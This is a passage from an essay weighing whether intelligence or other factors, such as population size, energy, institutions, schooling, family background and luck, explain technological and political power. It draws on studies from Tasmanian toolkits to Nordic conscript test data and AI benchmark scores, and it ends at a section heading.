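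Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed that a smaller population can lose skills even if nobody becomes less intelligent. In his model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most learners do worse than that person, typically by an amount $\alpha$. Their results also vary, with a spread of $\beta$, so a few lucky or inventive learners surpass the person they copied.

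The scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. In such a distribution, the best of $N$ people is on average $\beta \ln N$ above the group's average. The learners' average is $\alpha - 0.577\beta$ below the person they all copy. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the gain from choosing the best model minus the loss in copying:

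$$\Delta \bar{z} = \beta \ln N - (\alpha - 0.577\beta) = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which gives the break-even population

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

The next table shows what happens to three skills of increasing difficulty, with $\beta$ set to 1.

| $\alpha/\beta$ | Break-even population | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
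|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 230 | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| 8 | 1,700 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 12,400 | −1.1 | −2.5 |

In Henrich's model, when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the easiest of three skills keeps improving, but more slowly. The middle one starts to decline, and the hardest was already declining at 4,000. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for any one craft, out of about 4,000 people. His model would explain why Tasmanians gradually made finer stone tools while they lost other tools. It would also explain why a lost skill did not return, since even if someone reinvented it, the next generation would begin to lose it again.

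Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities, so his model cannot show that ability is unimportant, and it in fact suggests that ability matters. Better learners would lose less in copying, which would lower $\alpha$. Population affects the result only through its logarithm, so a modest improvement in learning can have as much effect as a large increase in population. Each reduction of 1 in $\alpha/\beta$ cuts the break-even population by a factor of about 2.7. If better learning lowered the ratio from 10 to 8, a population of 1,700 could maintain a skill that previously needed 12,400.

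### Whether the model is realistic

*Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich, 2006) illustrates the assumptions with an archery example. A grandmaster who scores 150 on a test trains 1,000 novices. Their most common score is about 30, so $\alpha$ is 120. With $\beta$ at 20, the best student should score about 180 and become a better grandmaster than the first. In a class of ten, the best student would score only about 88, a loss of about two-fifths in one generation.

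This requires one student to score six times the typical result. Under the Gumbel curve, about one student in 400 beats the grandmaster. Under an ordinary bell curve with the same average and spread, only about one in 85,000 would. The best of 1,000 would be expected to score about 125, so the archers would lose skill even with the large class. Larger groups do better than small ones under either curve, but the population needed to keep a skill can be very different. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) similarly objects that the model needs implausibly high levels of skill to work as claimed.

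Some evidence supports the lopsided curve. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) cites Adrian Bell's study of women in Tonga who were learning a weaving technique that was new to them. Their skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ suggested that the technique could decline if the teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans had lost the technique after Europeans arrived, and weavers began to reconstruct it from an old museum piece. The study covers only one craft, learned by adults, so it does not establish the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for bone tools or boomerangs.

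Vaesen and colleagues object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size has no effect when people learn only from their parents. Henrich had already considered a mixture, in which a fraction $p$ of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent. He found that skill then changes at only $p$ times the original rate, but that the break-even population stays the same. That result depends on children copying their parents with no average loss. If copying a parent lost as much as copying an expert, and half of all learners copied parents, the break-even population for the middle skill would rise from 1,700 to about 2.8 million, keeping the model's other simplifications.

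Henrich and colleagues argue that children first learn from their parents and later turn to people who are clearly more skilled. When researchers asked Aka foragers in central Africa who had taught them, most named a parent, but boys and young men also learned from great elephant hunters. Learning in these two stages makes the mixed model more reasonable, because learners can keep what a parent taught them and switch only when they would gain from it.

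### What Tasmania lost

The Tasmanian evidence is disputed. Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argues that the islanders' tools were good enough for their needs, and that they more likely abandoned some skills because they had changed how they got their food. Vaesen and colleagues say that bone points are the only kind of object Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians kept up harder crafts, such as basket weaving and bark canoe building, which contradicts the prediction that the hardest skills disappear first.

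Henrich also counted fishing among the losses, since fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago. One archaeologist has suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that it would be just as puzzling if an island people had never fished. If they never did, the comparison with the mainland still shows that Tasmanians had simpler technology, but it is weaker evidence that they had lost a complex one.

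A cold, wet climate does not seem to explain the difference. The Yahgan and Ona of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a harsher climate and hunted similar animals. They had bows, harpoons, nets and sewn clothing, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. To compare more groups, Henrich scored each one by counting the parts in its most complicated food-getting tools. Temperature explained half of the variation in scores. It predicted a score of 27 for Tasmania, which scored 7. The Tiwi, another isolated island people north of Australia, scored 6 instead of the expected 15.

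Isolation would produce gaps like these. However, Henrich introduced this measure while defending his model, and he explained an exception afterwards. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean had more complex tools than their climate predicted, and he suggested that they might have had enough contact with mainland Asia to explain this. That may be true, but for the comparison to be a proper test, isolation has to be measured beforehand.

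### Toolkits on other islands and in the Arctic

The Pacific offers such a test, because sea separates its populations and early European records describe their tools. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared fishing equipment from ten island groups. According to the writer Matt Ridley, they scored each tool by its number of working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one and a crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. Islands with more people had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones.

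The smallest population, on Malekula, had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of fishing tool. Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Judging by these two alone, each doubling of the population went with about 24 percent more kinds of tool. The populations in between followed this pattern only loosely. The Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, whereas Tikopia had only 1,500 people and 22 kinds. Because there were ten cases and Hawaii was so much larger than the rest, a few unusual islands could change the result considerably.

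*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found a similar pattern among 40 groups of farmers and herders. Population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in their total number of parts, and the risk of running out of food did not explain this relation. Vaesen and colleagues point out that larger societies also have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who can practise a difficult craft full-time. Specialization might therefore explain why larger populations have better tools, without the process in Henrich's model.

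The theory fits hunter-gatherers less well. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared the effect of population with that of another factor, and only two supported an effect of population. Four found that tools were more complex only where the environment was riskier. A hunter who may get one chance at a seal, for example, has good reason to carry an elaborate harpoon. Henrich and colleagues reply that several of these studies share much of their data and one contains no statistical test. More importantly, they argue that if neighbouring groups exchange ideas, the relevant $N$ includes all of them, not just the people counted in a census of one group. This is correct, but it makes the theory hard to test on a continent, where nobody knows how many people each craftsman could learn from.

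The Polar Inuit of northern Greenland are a hard case for both sides. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* reports that they had complex tools although each person could learn from only a few hundred others. But an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears, which were among the group's most useful tools. The survivors went without them for about 40 years, until migrants from Baffin Island taught the group how to make them again. A small group can evidently keep complicated tools for a long time, but can also lose them when a few people die.

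*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) shows that population size matters much less in these models if complexity means how strongly a tool's parts depend on one another, rather than how hard the tool is to copy. Laboratory results on group size are also mixed, as the paper-plane and arrowhead experiments showed.

This dispute is about whether population explains the differences between toolkits, and neither side attributes them to differences in intelligence. Henrich's critics suggest risk, mobility or specialisation instead of population. If both sides are right to assume equal ability, peoples can differ several times over in the number and complexity of their tools for reasons unrelated to ability. But nobody gave these groups ability tests, so the comparison cannot show how much a difference in ability would have added.

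### What changed in the Industrial Revolution

In 1750 most people in Britain worked with muscles, wood, wind and water, much as their ancestors had. A century later Britain had railways, steamships and mechanised factories. According to Wrigley's figures, energy use per person in England and Wales rose about fivefold between the 1560s and the 1850s, while coal's share rose from a tenth to more than nine-tenths. Historians disagree about whether the crucial change was in people's abilities, their knowledge, the energy available or their institutions.

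The economic historian Gregory Clark makes the best-known case for a change in people. Using wills, he found that rich men in pre-industrial England left about twice as many surviving children as poor men did. He suggested that the traits that had helped them succeed, passed on through upbringing or genes, spread through the population. A standard formula shows how fast genes could have contributed:

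$$R = h^2 S$$

$R$ is the change per generation, $h^2$ is the heritability of the trait, and $S$ is the difference between the average for parents, counting each parent once per child, and the average for their whole generation. Suppose, for illustration, that heritability was 0.5 and that parents exceeded the average by one IQ point. The population would gain half a point per generation, which makes ten points over the 20 generations from 1250 to 1800, but only two over the century in which Britain industrialised. Selection could have helped make industrialisation possible, but it is too gradual to explain such a sudden rise.

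Ability can change faster through food and training. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda argue that British workers around 1750 were better fed, taller and more skilled than French ones, and that Britain had unusually many craftsmen able to build precise machinery. If they are right, developed ability was one of the inputs that differed between the two countries, and it may also have changed over time. The large rise in intelligence test scores came in the twentieth century, too late to have started industrialisation.

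Mokyr puts more weight on knowledge and the habit of applying it to practical problems. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 condensed steam to create a partial vacuum, so that air pressure pushed down a piston. Scientists had discovered only in the previous century that air has pressure. Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer found that French towns with more subscribers to the *Encyclopédie* grew faster once industrialisation began, while towns with higher literacy did not. A small group of well-informed people may therefore have mattered more than the average person's education. But subscribers were probably also richer and more able than their neighbours, so the finding does not separate the effect of knowledge from that of intelligence.

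Whether a new idea was worth using depended on the price of energy. Newcomen's first engines burned about 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, turning only about half a percent of the coal's energy into work. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that such a machine paid for itself only beside a coal mine, in a country where wages were high and coal was cheap. Britain had many such places, and engineers improved the engine as they used it. By the end of the eighteenth century, James Watt's engines needed roughly a fifth as much coal. An equally clever inventor in a country with low wages and expensive fuel would have had less reason to build one. But coal alone was not enough, since China also had large deposits and had used coal to make iron centuries earlier.

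Others credit institutions. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that after 1688 Parliament prevented the Crown from seizing property, which made long-term investment safer. The Dutch Republic also had secure property rights and plenty of capital, but it did not industrialise first. These explanations are compatible, since several inputs could have changed at once and reinforced one another.

In countries that industrialised later, some of the inputs changed while the population stayed nearly the same. In 1868 Japan had almost no steam power. Its government hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and bought machines, and by 1910 Japanese shipyards were building battleships. Genes can hardly have changed in two generations. Japan had gained access to techniques that others had spent 150 years developing, and a government determined to use them. Access alone was not enough, however.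 India had British-built railways nearly 20 years before Japan did, but its industry grew much more slowly under a colonial government that bought most of the country's locomotives from Britain.

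## Measurements of people, groups and countries

Modern states have tested the abilities of millions of people, and some can link the results to those people's later patents, pay and public offices. The best records come from Finland, Norway and Sweden, where for decades most young men took an ability test for the army. Nobody tested Tasmanian toolmakers or the engineers who built Britain's first steam engines.

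### Who becomes an inventor

In 2017 Philippe Aghion and three colleagues linked the test scores of Finnish conscripts to patents and to records of the men's parents. They used the visuospatial part of the test, in which the conscript picks the missing piece of a pattern, because schooling probably affects it less than it affects verbal or arithmetic questions. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, and the score mattered more for inventing than for becoming a doctor or a lawyer. The relation held after controls for the parents' income and education, and it held between brothers close in age, so differences between families don't fully explain it.

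*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), by the economist Marko Terviö, cites later figures from the same team showing that about 7 percent of the men with the highest visuospatial score are inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median. The share rises steeply, but about 93 percent of the highest scorers have no patent.

In both Finland and the United States, children of the richest parents are about ten times as likely to invent as children of the poorest. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) examined this gap among 1.45 million Finns, of whom 9,844 were inventors. Much of the link with parents' income disappeared once they controlled for parents' education. To test whether the education itself made a difference, they used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when that parent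 was 19. Parents with a university nearby were more likely to get a degree, and the distance presumably had little to do with their children's talent. By this method, having a parent with a master's degree greatly raised a child's chance of inventing, and the results were similar among the men with test scores. The effect became much weaker after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the 1970s, which suggests that schools can provide part of what educated parents do.

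In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) followed about 430,000 pupils from New York City's public schools, born between 1979 and 1985. By 2014, 452 of them had applied for or received a patent. Maths scores in third grade, at about age eight, already predicted who would invent. English scores added no predictive power once the researchers accounted for maths, so the relevant skill was more specific than doing well at school.

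Bell and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap in invention between rich and poor children these scores explain. In the top fifth of families by income, 1.93 children per 1,000 became inventors, compared with 0.52 per 1,000 in the other families, a gap of 1.41. The researchers sorted the pupils into 20 bands by third-grade maths score and calculated that 0.96 per 1,000 of the poorer children would have become inventors if they had been spread across the bands in the same way as the richer ones. That would reduce the gap to 0.97, so third-grade scores account for 31 percent of the original gap. Eighth-grade scores account for 48 percent, either because poorer children had fallen behind by then or because later tests measure ability better.

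Among children from richer families, those with top maths scores were much more likely to become inventors than the rest, but among children from poorer families, they were only slightly more likely. As a result, in the top 5 percent by third-grade score, children from richer families were more than twice as likely to become inventors as those from poorer families. Aghion's team also found in 2017 that a high score raised the chance of inventing by more when the father earned more. This fits the product form of the relation, since ability adds little to a child's chance of inventing without access to the knowledge or contacts that inventors need.

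One test at age eight is a noisy measure of ability, so a better measure would probably explain more of the gap. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this, and they offer separate evidence that surroundings matter. The patent office sorts inventions into 445 narrow classes, with separate ones for modulators and oscillators, two components of communications equipment. Children of inventors were at least five times as likely to patent in their father's exact class as in the class most similar to it. Anyone is unlikely to inherit a talent for modulators but not for oscillators. Where people grow up has a similarly specific effect. Among people who now live in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley are especially likely to patent in computing, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, are especially likely to patent in that field.

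Among children whose families moved to an inventive area, those who moved at a younger age were more likely to become inventors. Bell and colleagues estimate that growing up in an area like Austin rather than one like New Orleans raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37 percent. They also estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from lower-income families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families. If that is even roughly right, most of the country's capacity to invent goes unused, and its technological power depends heavily on who gets the chance to invent.

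### Differences among the very able

Some psychologists have suggested that extra ability stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. The longest study of this question began in 1971, when Julian Stanley started giving the SAT, a college entrance test, to mathematically gifted 12- and 13-year-olds in Maryland. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues have followed several groups of these children ever since.

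A 2014 study described 1,650 people who had scored in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning and were by then about 50. Together they held 681 patents and had published 7,572 scientific and scholarly articles. About 4 percent had tenure at a major research university, and 2.3 percent were top executives at large or well-known companies. Those rates are high, but most of the group had ordinary professional careers.

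Even within the top 1 percent, children who scored in the top quarter on a test of a few hours at age 13 were roughly three times as likely to hold a patent later as those in the bottom quarter. Lubinski and Benbow's team also found that among people with the same kind of degree, higher scorers produced more patents and scientific papers, so entry to better courses does not explain the whole difference. These comparisons usually don't control for family income, and all the children had parents or teachers who entered them for a talent search. Bell's results suggest that high-scoring children from such families would be unusually likely to become inventors.

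In 2013 the same team looked at 563 participants who had also taken a test of spatial ability at 13. Maths and verbal scores together accounted for 10.8 percent of the variation in who later obtained patents or published in different fields, and spatial ability accounted for another 7.6 percent. A general score therefore leaves out something important for technology, as the experiment with towers also suggested.

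### Pay at the top

Pay is easier to measure than technological power, but it is only an indirect indicator of it. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their cognitive test scores as conscripts. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The most prestigious jobs showed a similar but weaker pattern. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that family resources or luck probably explain extreme success better than ability does.

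Terviö tried to reproduce the plateau with data on 336,000 Finnish men, also measuring earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, but could not. Average scores kept rising with earnings, and rose faster near the top. Among the highest-paid 1 percent, 29 percent scored in the top band of a nine-point scale. That band was designed to hold about 4 percent of conscripts, although it had grown as scores rose. He calls the difference from Sweden a mystery. The Finnish earnings figures, unlike the Swedish ones, include income from a man's own business. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes a later study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö, which also found scores rising faster near the top in Norway.

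In Finland, the average score of the top 1 percent of earners is at the 80th percentile, which is no higher than the Swedish plateau. Top earners in all three countries are therefore clearly above average in ability but well short of exceptional, and the countries differ mainly in whether scores keep rising at the very highest earnings levels. Low scores are also rare among top earners. Terviö found that the middle half of scores spans 1.5 standard deviations among men in the lower half of the earnings distribution but only 0.9 among the top earners, while some high scorers earn very little. Ability therefore looks more like a requirement for high pay than a guarantee of it.

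Pay can also change when ability doesn't. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must* used the Swedish scores to study finance, where wages had risen extraordinarily over several decades, and found that the people working there had not become more talented, on average or at the top. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators received only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. This weakens Grace's argument from the ordinary lives of geniuses.

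Two wage studies count against Gloor's expectation that ability brings greater rewards as technology advances. Gonzalo Castex and Evgenia Kogan Dechter compared young Americans in the 1980s and the 2000s and found that the wage advantage of a high test score had fallen by 30 to 50 percent. Per-Anders Edin and his colleagues found that in Sweden, between 1992 and 2013, the reward for non-cognitive skills, such as working well with others, rose relative to the reward for cognitive ability. Technology advanced a great deal in both periods. Gloor could still be right about what able people invent, which these studies did not measure.

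### Chief executives and politicians

Holding office is a more direct measure of power over other people. In 2018 Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer published a study of more than a million Swedish men, some of whom later ran companies. Each man had taken the army's cognitive test at about 18, and a psychologist had interviewed him to rate traits such as persistence and emotional stability.

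The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent of men for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114, and in the top 5 percent for a combination of cognitive ability, the psychologist's rating and height. For each of these chief executives, there were more than a hundred male managers who had a better combination of these traits but did not run a large company.

Ernesto Dal Bó and his colleagues (2017) did the same for Swedish politicians. Mayors and members of parliament scored more than half a standard deviation above the average man. They also scored higher than their own brothers, so the difference does not come only from growing up in a privileged family. Politicians' parents were fairly typical of the population in income and occupation. Sweden may be unusual in this, since its parties choose most candidates from lists and its schools and universities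 are free. Someone who inherits a dictatorship or a fortune has not been selected in this way.

### Why the most powerful are seldom the most intelligent

A correlation between ability and power is compatible with all this. If both follow a bell curve and correlate at $r$, people who are $z$ standard deviations above average in power will be

$$r \times z$$

standard deviations above average in ability. With a correlation of 0.3, people 4 standard deviations up in power average 1.2 up in ability, which is an IQ of 118. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, chosen because it is close to what studies of income and occupation usually find. The table shows what it implies.

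| Power, in standard deviations above average | Share of people at least this powerful | Average IQ at this level | Share with an IQ over 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 104.5 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 109 | 7% |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 113.5 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 118 | 20% |

People at the top of the table are eleven times as likely as people of average power to have an IQ over 130, but four out of five of them don't. An IQ of 160 or more is as rare as that level of power. About one in 600 people at the top would have one, compared with one in 32,000 in the whole population. An IQ that high therefore multiplies a person's chances of reaching the top about fiftyfold. Almost nobody at the top has one because far more people have an IQ of 118, and some of them also have the ambition, family, health and luck that power requires.

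The top 1 percent of earners average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on such a curve. The scores found in Sweden and Finland are close to one standard deviation above the mean, which fits a correlation of somewhat under 0.4. The formula is less reliable at the extremes, because it assumes a straight-line relationship that nobody can check there. If the Swedish plateau is real, the most powerful people are less able than the table suggests.

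Patel remarks that the physicists are not running the world. By the same formula, with a correlation of 0.3, people 4 standard deviations above average in ability would average 1.2 standard deviations above it in power. That is higher than 88 percent of the population but far below the level of a national leader. We would expect few physicists in high office whether the correlation was 0.3 or zero, so their absence cannot show which is right. Many physicists also have no wish to govern, and one who did, Angela Merkel, led Germany for 16 years. Patel adds that extreme power might correlate even less with abstract intelligence than with height. This appears to be wrong for large Swedish companies, whose chief executives stand out more for their test scores than for their height. Nobody has comparable scores for heads of government around the world.

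John von Neumann is the usual example on the other side. One argument in the exchange between Baumann and Gloor is that he accomplished far more than anyone could have with an average brain. Vinding accepts that von Neumann was a genius, but says he would have been a poor choice of leader if the goal were to dominate the world, since he reportedly wanted to start bombing at once. Vinding would rather study the mind of Putin or Trump.

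These two claims concern different kinds of power. Von Neumann worked out much of the mathematics of the implosion that set off the first plutonium bomb. In 1945 he wrote a report describing the basic design that most computers still follow, and in the 1950s he chaired the committee that urged the United States to build long-range missiles. He added a great deal to American technological power but never commanded it, and the government did not launch the early attack on the Soviet Union that he favoured. His case therefore supports a link between ability and creating technology, but Vinding is right that it is no evidence of a link between ability and political power.

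This is only one case, and others might soon have done the same things. The engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly had already worked out part of the computer design and resented his getting the credit. Von Neumann also had the kind of childhood that is an advantage according to Bell's results. His father was a rich Budapest banker who hired private tutors for him, including a professional mathematician. Without that start, he might have been just as clever but might not have had the chance to work on the bomb.

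### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

If technology depends on groups, the ability of a group may matter more than the ability of its members. In 2010 Anita Woolley and her colleagues tested 699 people, in groups of two to five, across two studies. The groups solved visual puzzles, thought up uses for a brick, made moral judgements together and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. In the first study, a single factor, which Woolley called collective intelligence, or c, accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores and predicted how well the groups later played draughts against a computer.

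c depended surprisingly little on the members' own test scores, correlating at only 0.15 with the group's average and 0.19 with its highest score. Groups did better if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and if no one dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also did better, which Woolley and her colleagues attributed mainly to women's higher scores on the eyes test. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a common factor, and concluded that how a group works together predicts this factor better than its members' skill does.

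Other researchers got very different results. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found in three studies with 312 people that individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, while turn-taking and the number of women had no effect. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed several earlier samples and doubted that there is a general factor. They suspected that some groups made little effort on any of the tasks, which would make the scores rise and fall together.

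Assigning people to groups at random can also make members' ability look unimportant, because it reduces the differences between groups. Individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15 points, but the average IQs of random groups of three have a standard deviation of only $15/\sqrt{3}$, or about 8.7. Since the groups differ less in average ability, it can explain less of the variation in their performance. Outside such studies, people are not grouped at random. The engineers at a chip maker differ from a random group by far more than 8.7 points, and a study of random groups cannot show how much that difference contributes to their performance.

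All of these groups worked for a few hours on tasks that needed no special knowledge, and then dispersed. A group's c may well indicate how well it runs a meeting, but these studies don't test whether a group with a high c would design a better engine over ten years.

### National scores and national wealth

The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a country's average IQ score matters much more to its prosperity than a person's own score matters to theirs. He and Joel Schneider had calculated that one extra IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher wages for an individual, but about 6 percent more income per person when a country's average rises by a point. A ten-point gap would therefore mean a difference of 10 percent between two people and 79 percent between two countries. Patel cites Jones to explain why clever societies are especially powerful but clever people are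 not. On this account, people in clever societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate to build semiconductors, and much of the benefit goes to their neighbours.

Experiments offer some support for the part about cooperation. In a study published in 2019, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos grouped people by test score and had them play many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Players in high-scoring groups learned to cooperate most of the time, while cooperation declined in low-scoring groups. The difference came mostly from how well players kept track of a long-term advantage, and it shrank when cheating became more tempting. The players were students in a laboratory, so the results are only weak evidence about the income of countries.

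The data behind Jones's national figures are a worse problem. Many studies of this kind use average IQs that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002 for 185 countries. Lynn believed that races differ genetically in intelligence. They had no test results for 104 of the countries and estimated those scores from neighbouring countries. El Salvador's score of 84, for example, is the rounded average of Guatemala's 79 and Colombia's 88. Later versions replaced some of these estimates with scores from tiny or unsuitable samples. Angola's score came from 19 people, and Eritrea's from children in orphanages.

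The choice of studies also pushed some figures down. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas searched for studies systematically in 2010 and got about 80. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing in Africa as in Europe. Someone who has never seen a multiple-choice test or an abstract pattern puzzle will do badly for reasons unrelated to their ability to reason. Such errors are largest in poor countries, which creates a link in the data between low scores and low income. Analyses that rely on these figures should carry very little weight.

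School tests are better, because international organisations give the same questions to large, representative samples of pupils. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared maths and science results from tests between 1964 and 2003 with economic growth in 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. After controlling for initial income and years of schooling, they found that income per person grew about 2 percentage points a year faster where pupils scored one standard deviation higher. Over 40 years, that would more than double income relative to a country with lower scores. The estimate fell to about 1.3 points when they also controlled for openness to trade and secure property rights. Years of schooling made no further difference once test scores were taken into account.

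Some of these tests took place after much of the growth they are supposed to explain. To check whether this mattered, Hanushek and Woessmann used only tests from before the mid-1980s to predict growth after 1980, and found a relation at least as strong. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye (2017) compared the scores with growth in later decades and found a much weaker one. With a few dozen countries, the result depends a good deal on the years chosen. China, South Korea and Taiwan had high scores and very fast growth, but they had much in common besides their schools.

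A comparison of immigrants in the United States avoids part of this difficulty. Among immigrants who went to school in their home countries, those from countries with higher test scores earned more. Among those who came young enough to attend American schools, the home country's scores made no difference to earnings. Hanushek and Woessmann take this as evidence that the tests reflect what schools teach and that employers pay for it. The result also counts against treating national scores as a measure of innate ability.

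The scores therefore measure mostly acquired skill, which Cattell called crystallised intelligence, and national income is not the same as technological power. Qatar is among the richest countries per person because it has a lot of gas and few citizens, but its pupils score well below the average for developed countries. North and South Korea show how far countries can diverge even when they start with the same population. When they separated in 1945, they shared a language, culture and school system, and the South had less heavy industry. South Korea's income per person is now nearly 30 times the North's. North Korea has concentrated its limited technology on weapons, so it can build a nuclear missile but cannot provide reliable electricity at night.

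### How wealth and schooling raise test scores

Countries can also score higher because they are richer. The strongest evidence is the rise of test scores over the twentieth century, called the Flynn effect, which James Flynn documented in many countries in the 1980s. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) pooled results from nearly 4 million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of about 2.8 IQ points a decade. The Finnish conscripts' scores rose faster. According to Terviö's figures, the average rose from 5.05 to 5.87 on the nine-point scale between men born in 1962 and those born around 1975. Each point on the scale is half a standard deviation, so they gained about 6 IQ points in 13 years.

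People in 1910 ran farms, railways and banks, so a gain of 2.8 points a decade can't be taken literally. It would mean that their average IQ was about 70 by the standards of 2010, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Flynn's explanation was that modern life had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, which the tests require. The rise is much too fast to be genetic, so two populations with the same innate potential can differ by 15 points or more if they live 50 years apart. Poor countries today often have schools and health care like those that rich countries had in the past.

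Schooling is one cause of higher IQ scores. In the 1950s and 1960s Norway raised compulsory education from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway compared conscripts affected by the change and estimated that each additional year raised IQ by 3.7 points. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated a gain of 1 to 5 points per year of schooling. Critics argue that schooling may improve particular skills more than general intelligence, but the scores used to compare countries don't separate the two.

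Health also affects intelligence. Iodine deficiency during pregnancy harms a child's brain development, and the deficiency used to be common far from the sea. American companies began adding iodine to salt in 1924. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimate that this raised IQ by about 15 points in the most iodine-deficient quarter of the population. Iodising salt costs a few cents per person a year, but a country needs factories, roads and a working government to supply it to everyone.

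Jones attributes the gap between 1 percent and 6 percent to cooperation and saving, but it could also arise because higher income raises scores. Suppose that each doubling of a country's income raises its average score by 5 points, through schools and health, and that scores have no effect on income. A country with twice another's income would then score 5 points higher, and an economist who assumed that scores cause income would conclude that each point raises income by 15 percent. Scores also vary for other reasons, which would lower that figure, but it could easily remain as high as the 6 percent that Jones reports. The same calculation for individuals would show a much smaller effect, because people in one country share its schools, roads and hospitals. The national data cannot show how much of the gap comes from cooperation and saving and how much from the effect of income on scores.

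In some rich countries the rise in scores has since stopped or reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg reported in 2018 that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose with birth year until the mid-1970s and then fell. The same rise and fall appeared when they compared brothers, so neither genes nor immigration can explain it. The fall is a few points and may reflect changes in teaching more than in reasoning. Norwegians born after the peak still work with far more powerful technology than their parents had. This includes electric cars, which now make up most new cars sold in Norway and were nearly all designed abroad.

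## AI systems: test scores and effects in the world

People's test scores rise by a few points a decade, and their schools, food and incomes change over the same period. The scores of AI systems have risen much faster, while factories, power grids, laws and government offices have changed little. AI systems are therefore the closest thing to an experiment in which only ability changes, though developers have also given newer systems more tools and more permission to act.

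AI systems' scores have risen quickly on FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched its hardest tier of research-level problems in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of them. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro model solved 31 percent.

### What the scores measure

FrontierMath measures skill at only one kind of task. Scores on other tests have risen too, but nearly all of those tests consist of questions that a system can answer on a computer, usually with a definite right answer. In slides for a talk called *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

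A high score can also hide odd failures, as one would expect if AI is a strange intelligence in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi 2026) describes tests of whether language models can work out what other people think. One team found that GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most of these tests, while another found that performance dropped substantially when the researchers reworded the questions. Those models are now old, but a high score can still hide this kind of failure. Bakshi argues that higher benchmark scores are no evidence that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence. That goes too far, because a system that improves on many unrelated tests has become more general by the ordinary definition, although its scores don't show how much more general.

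### Whether power comes from intelligence or tools

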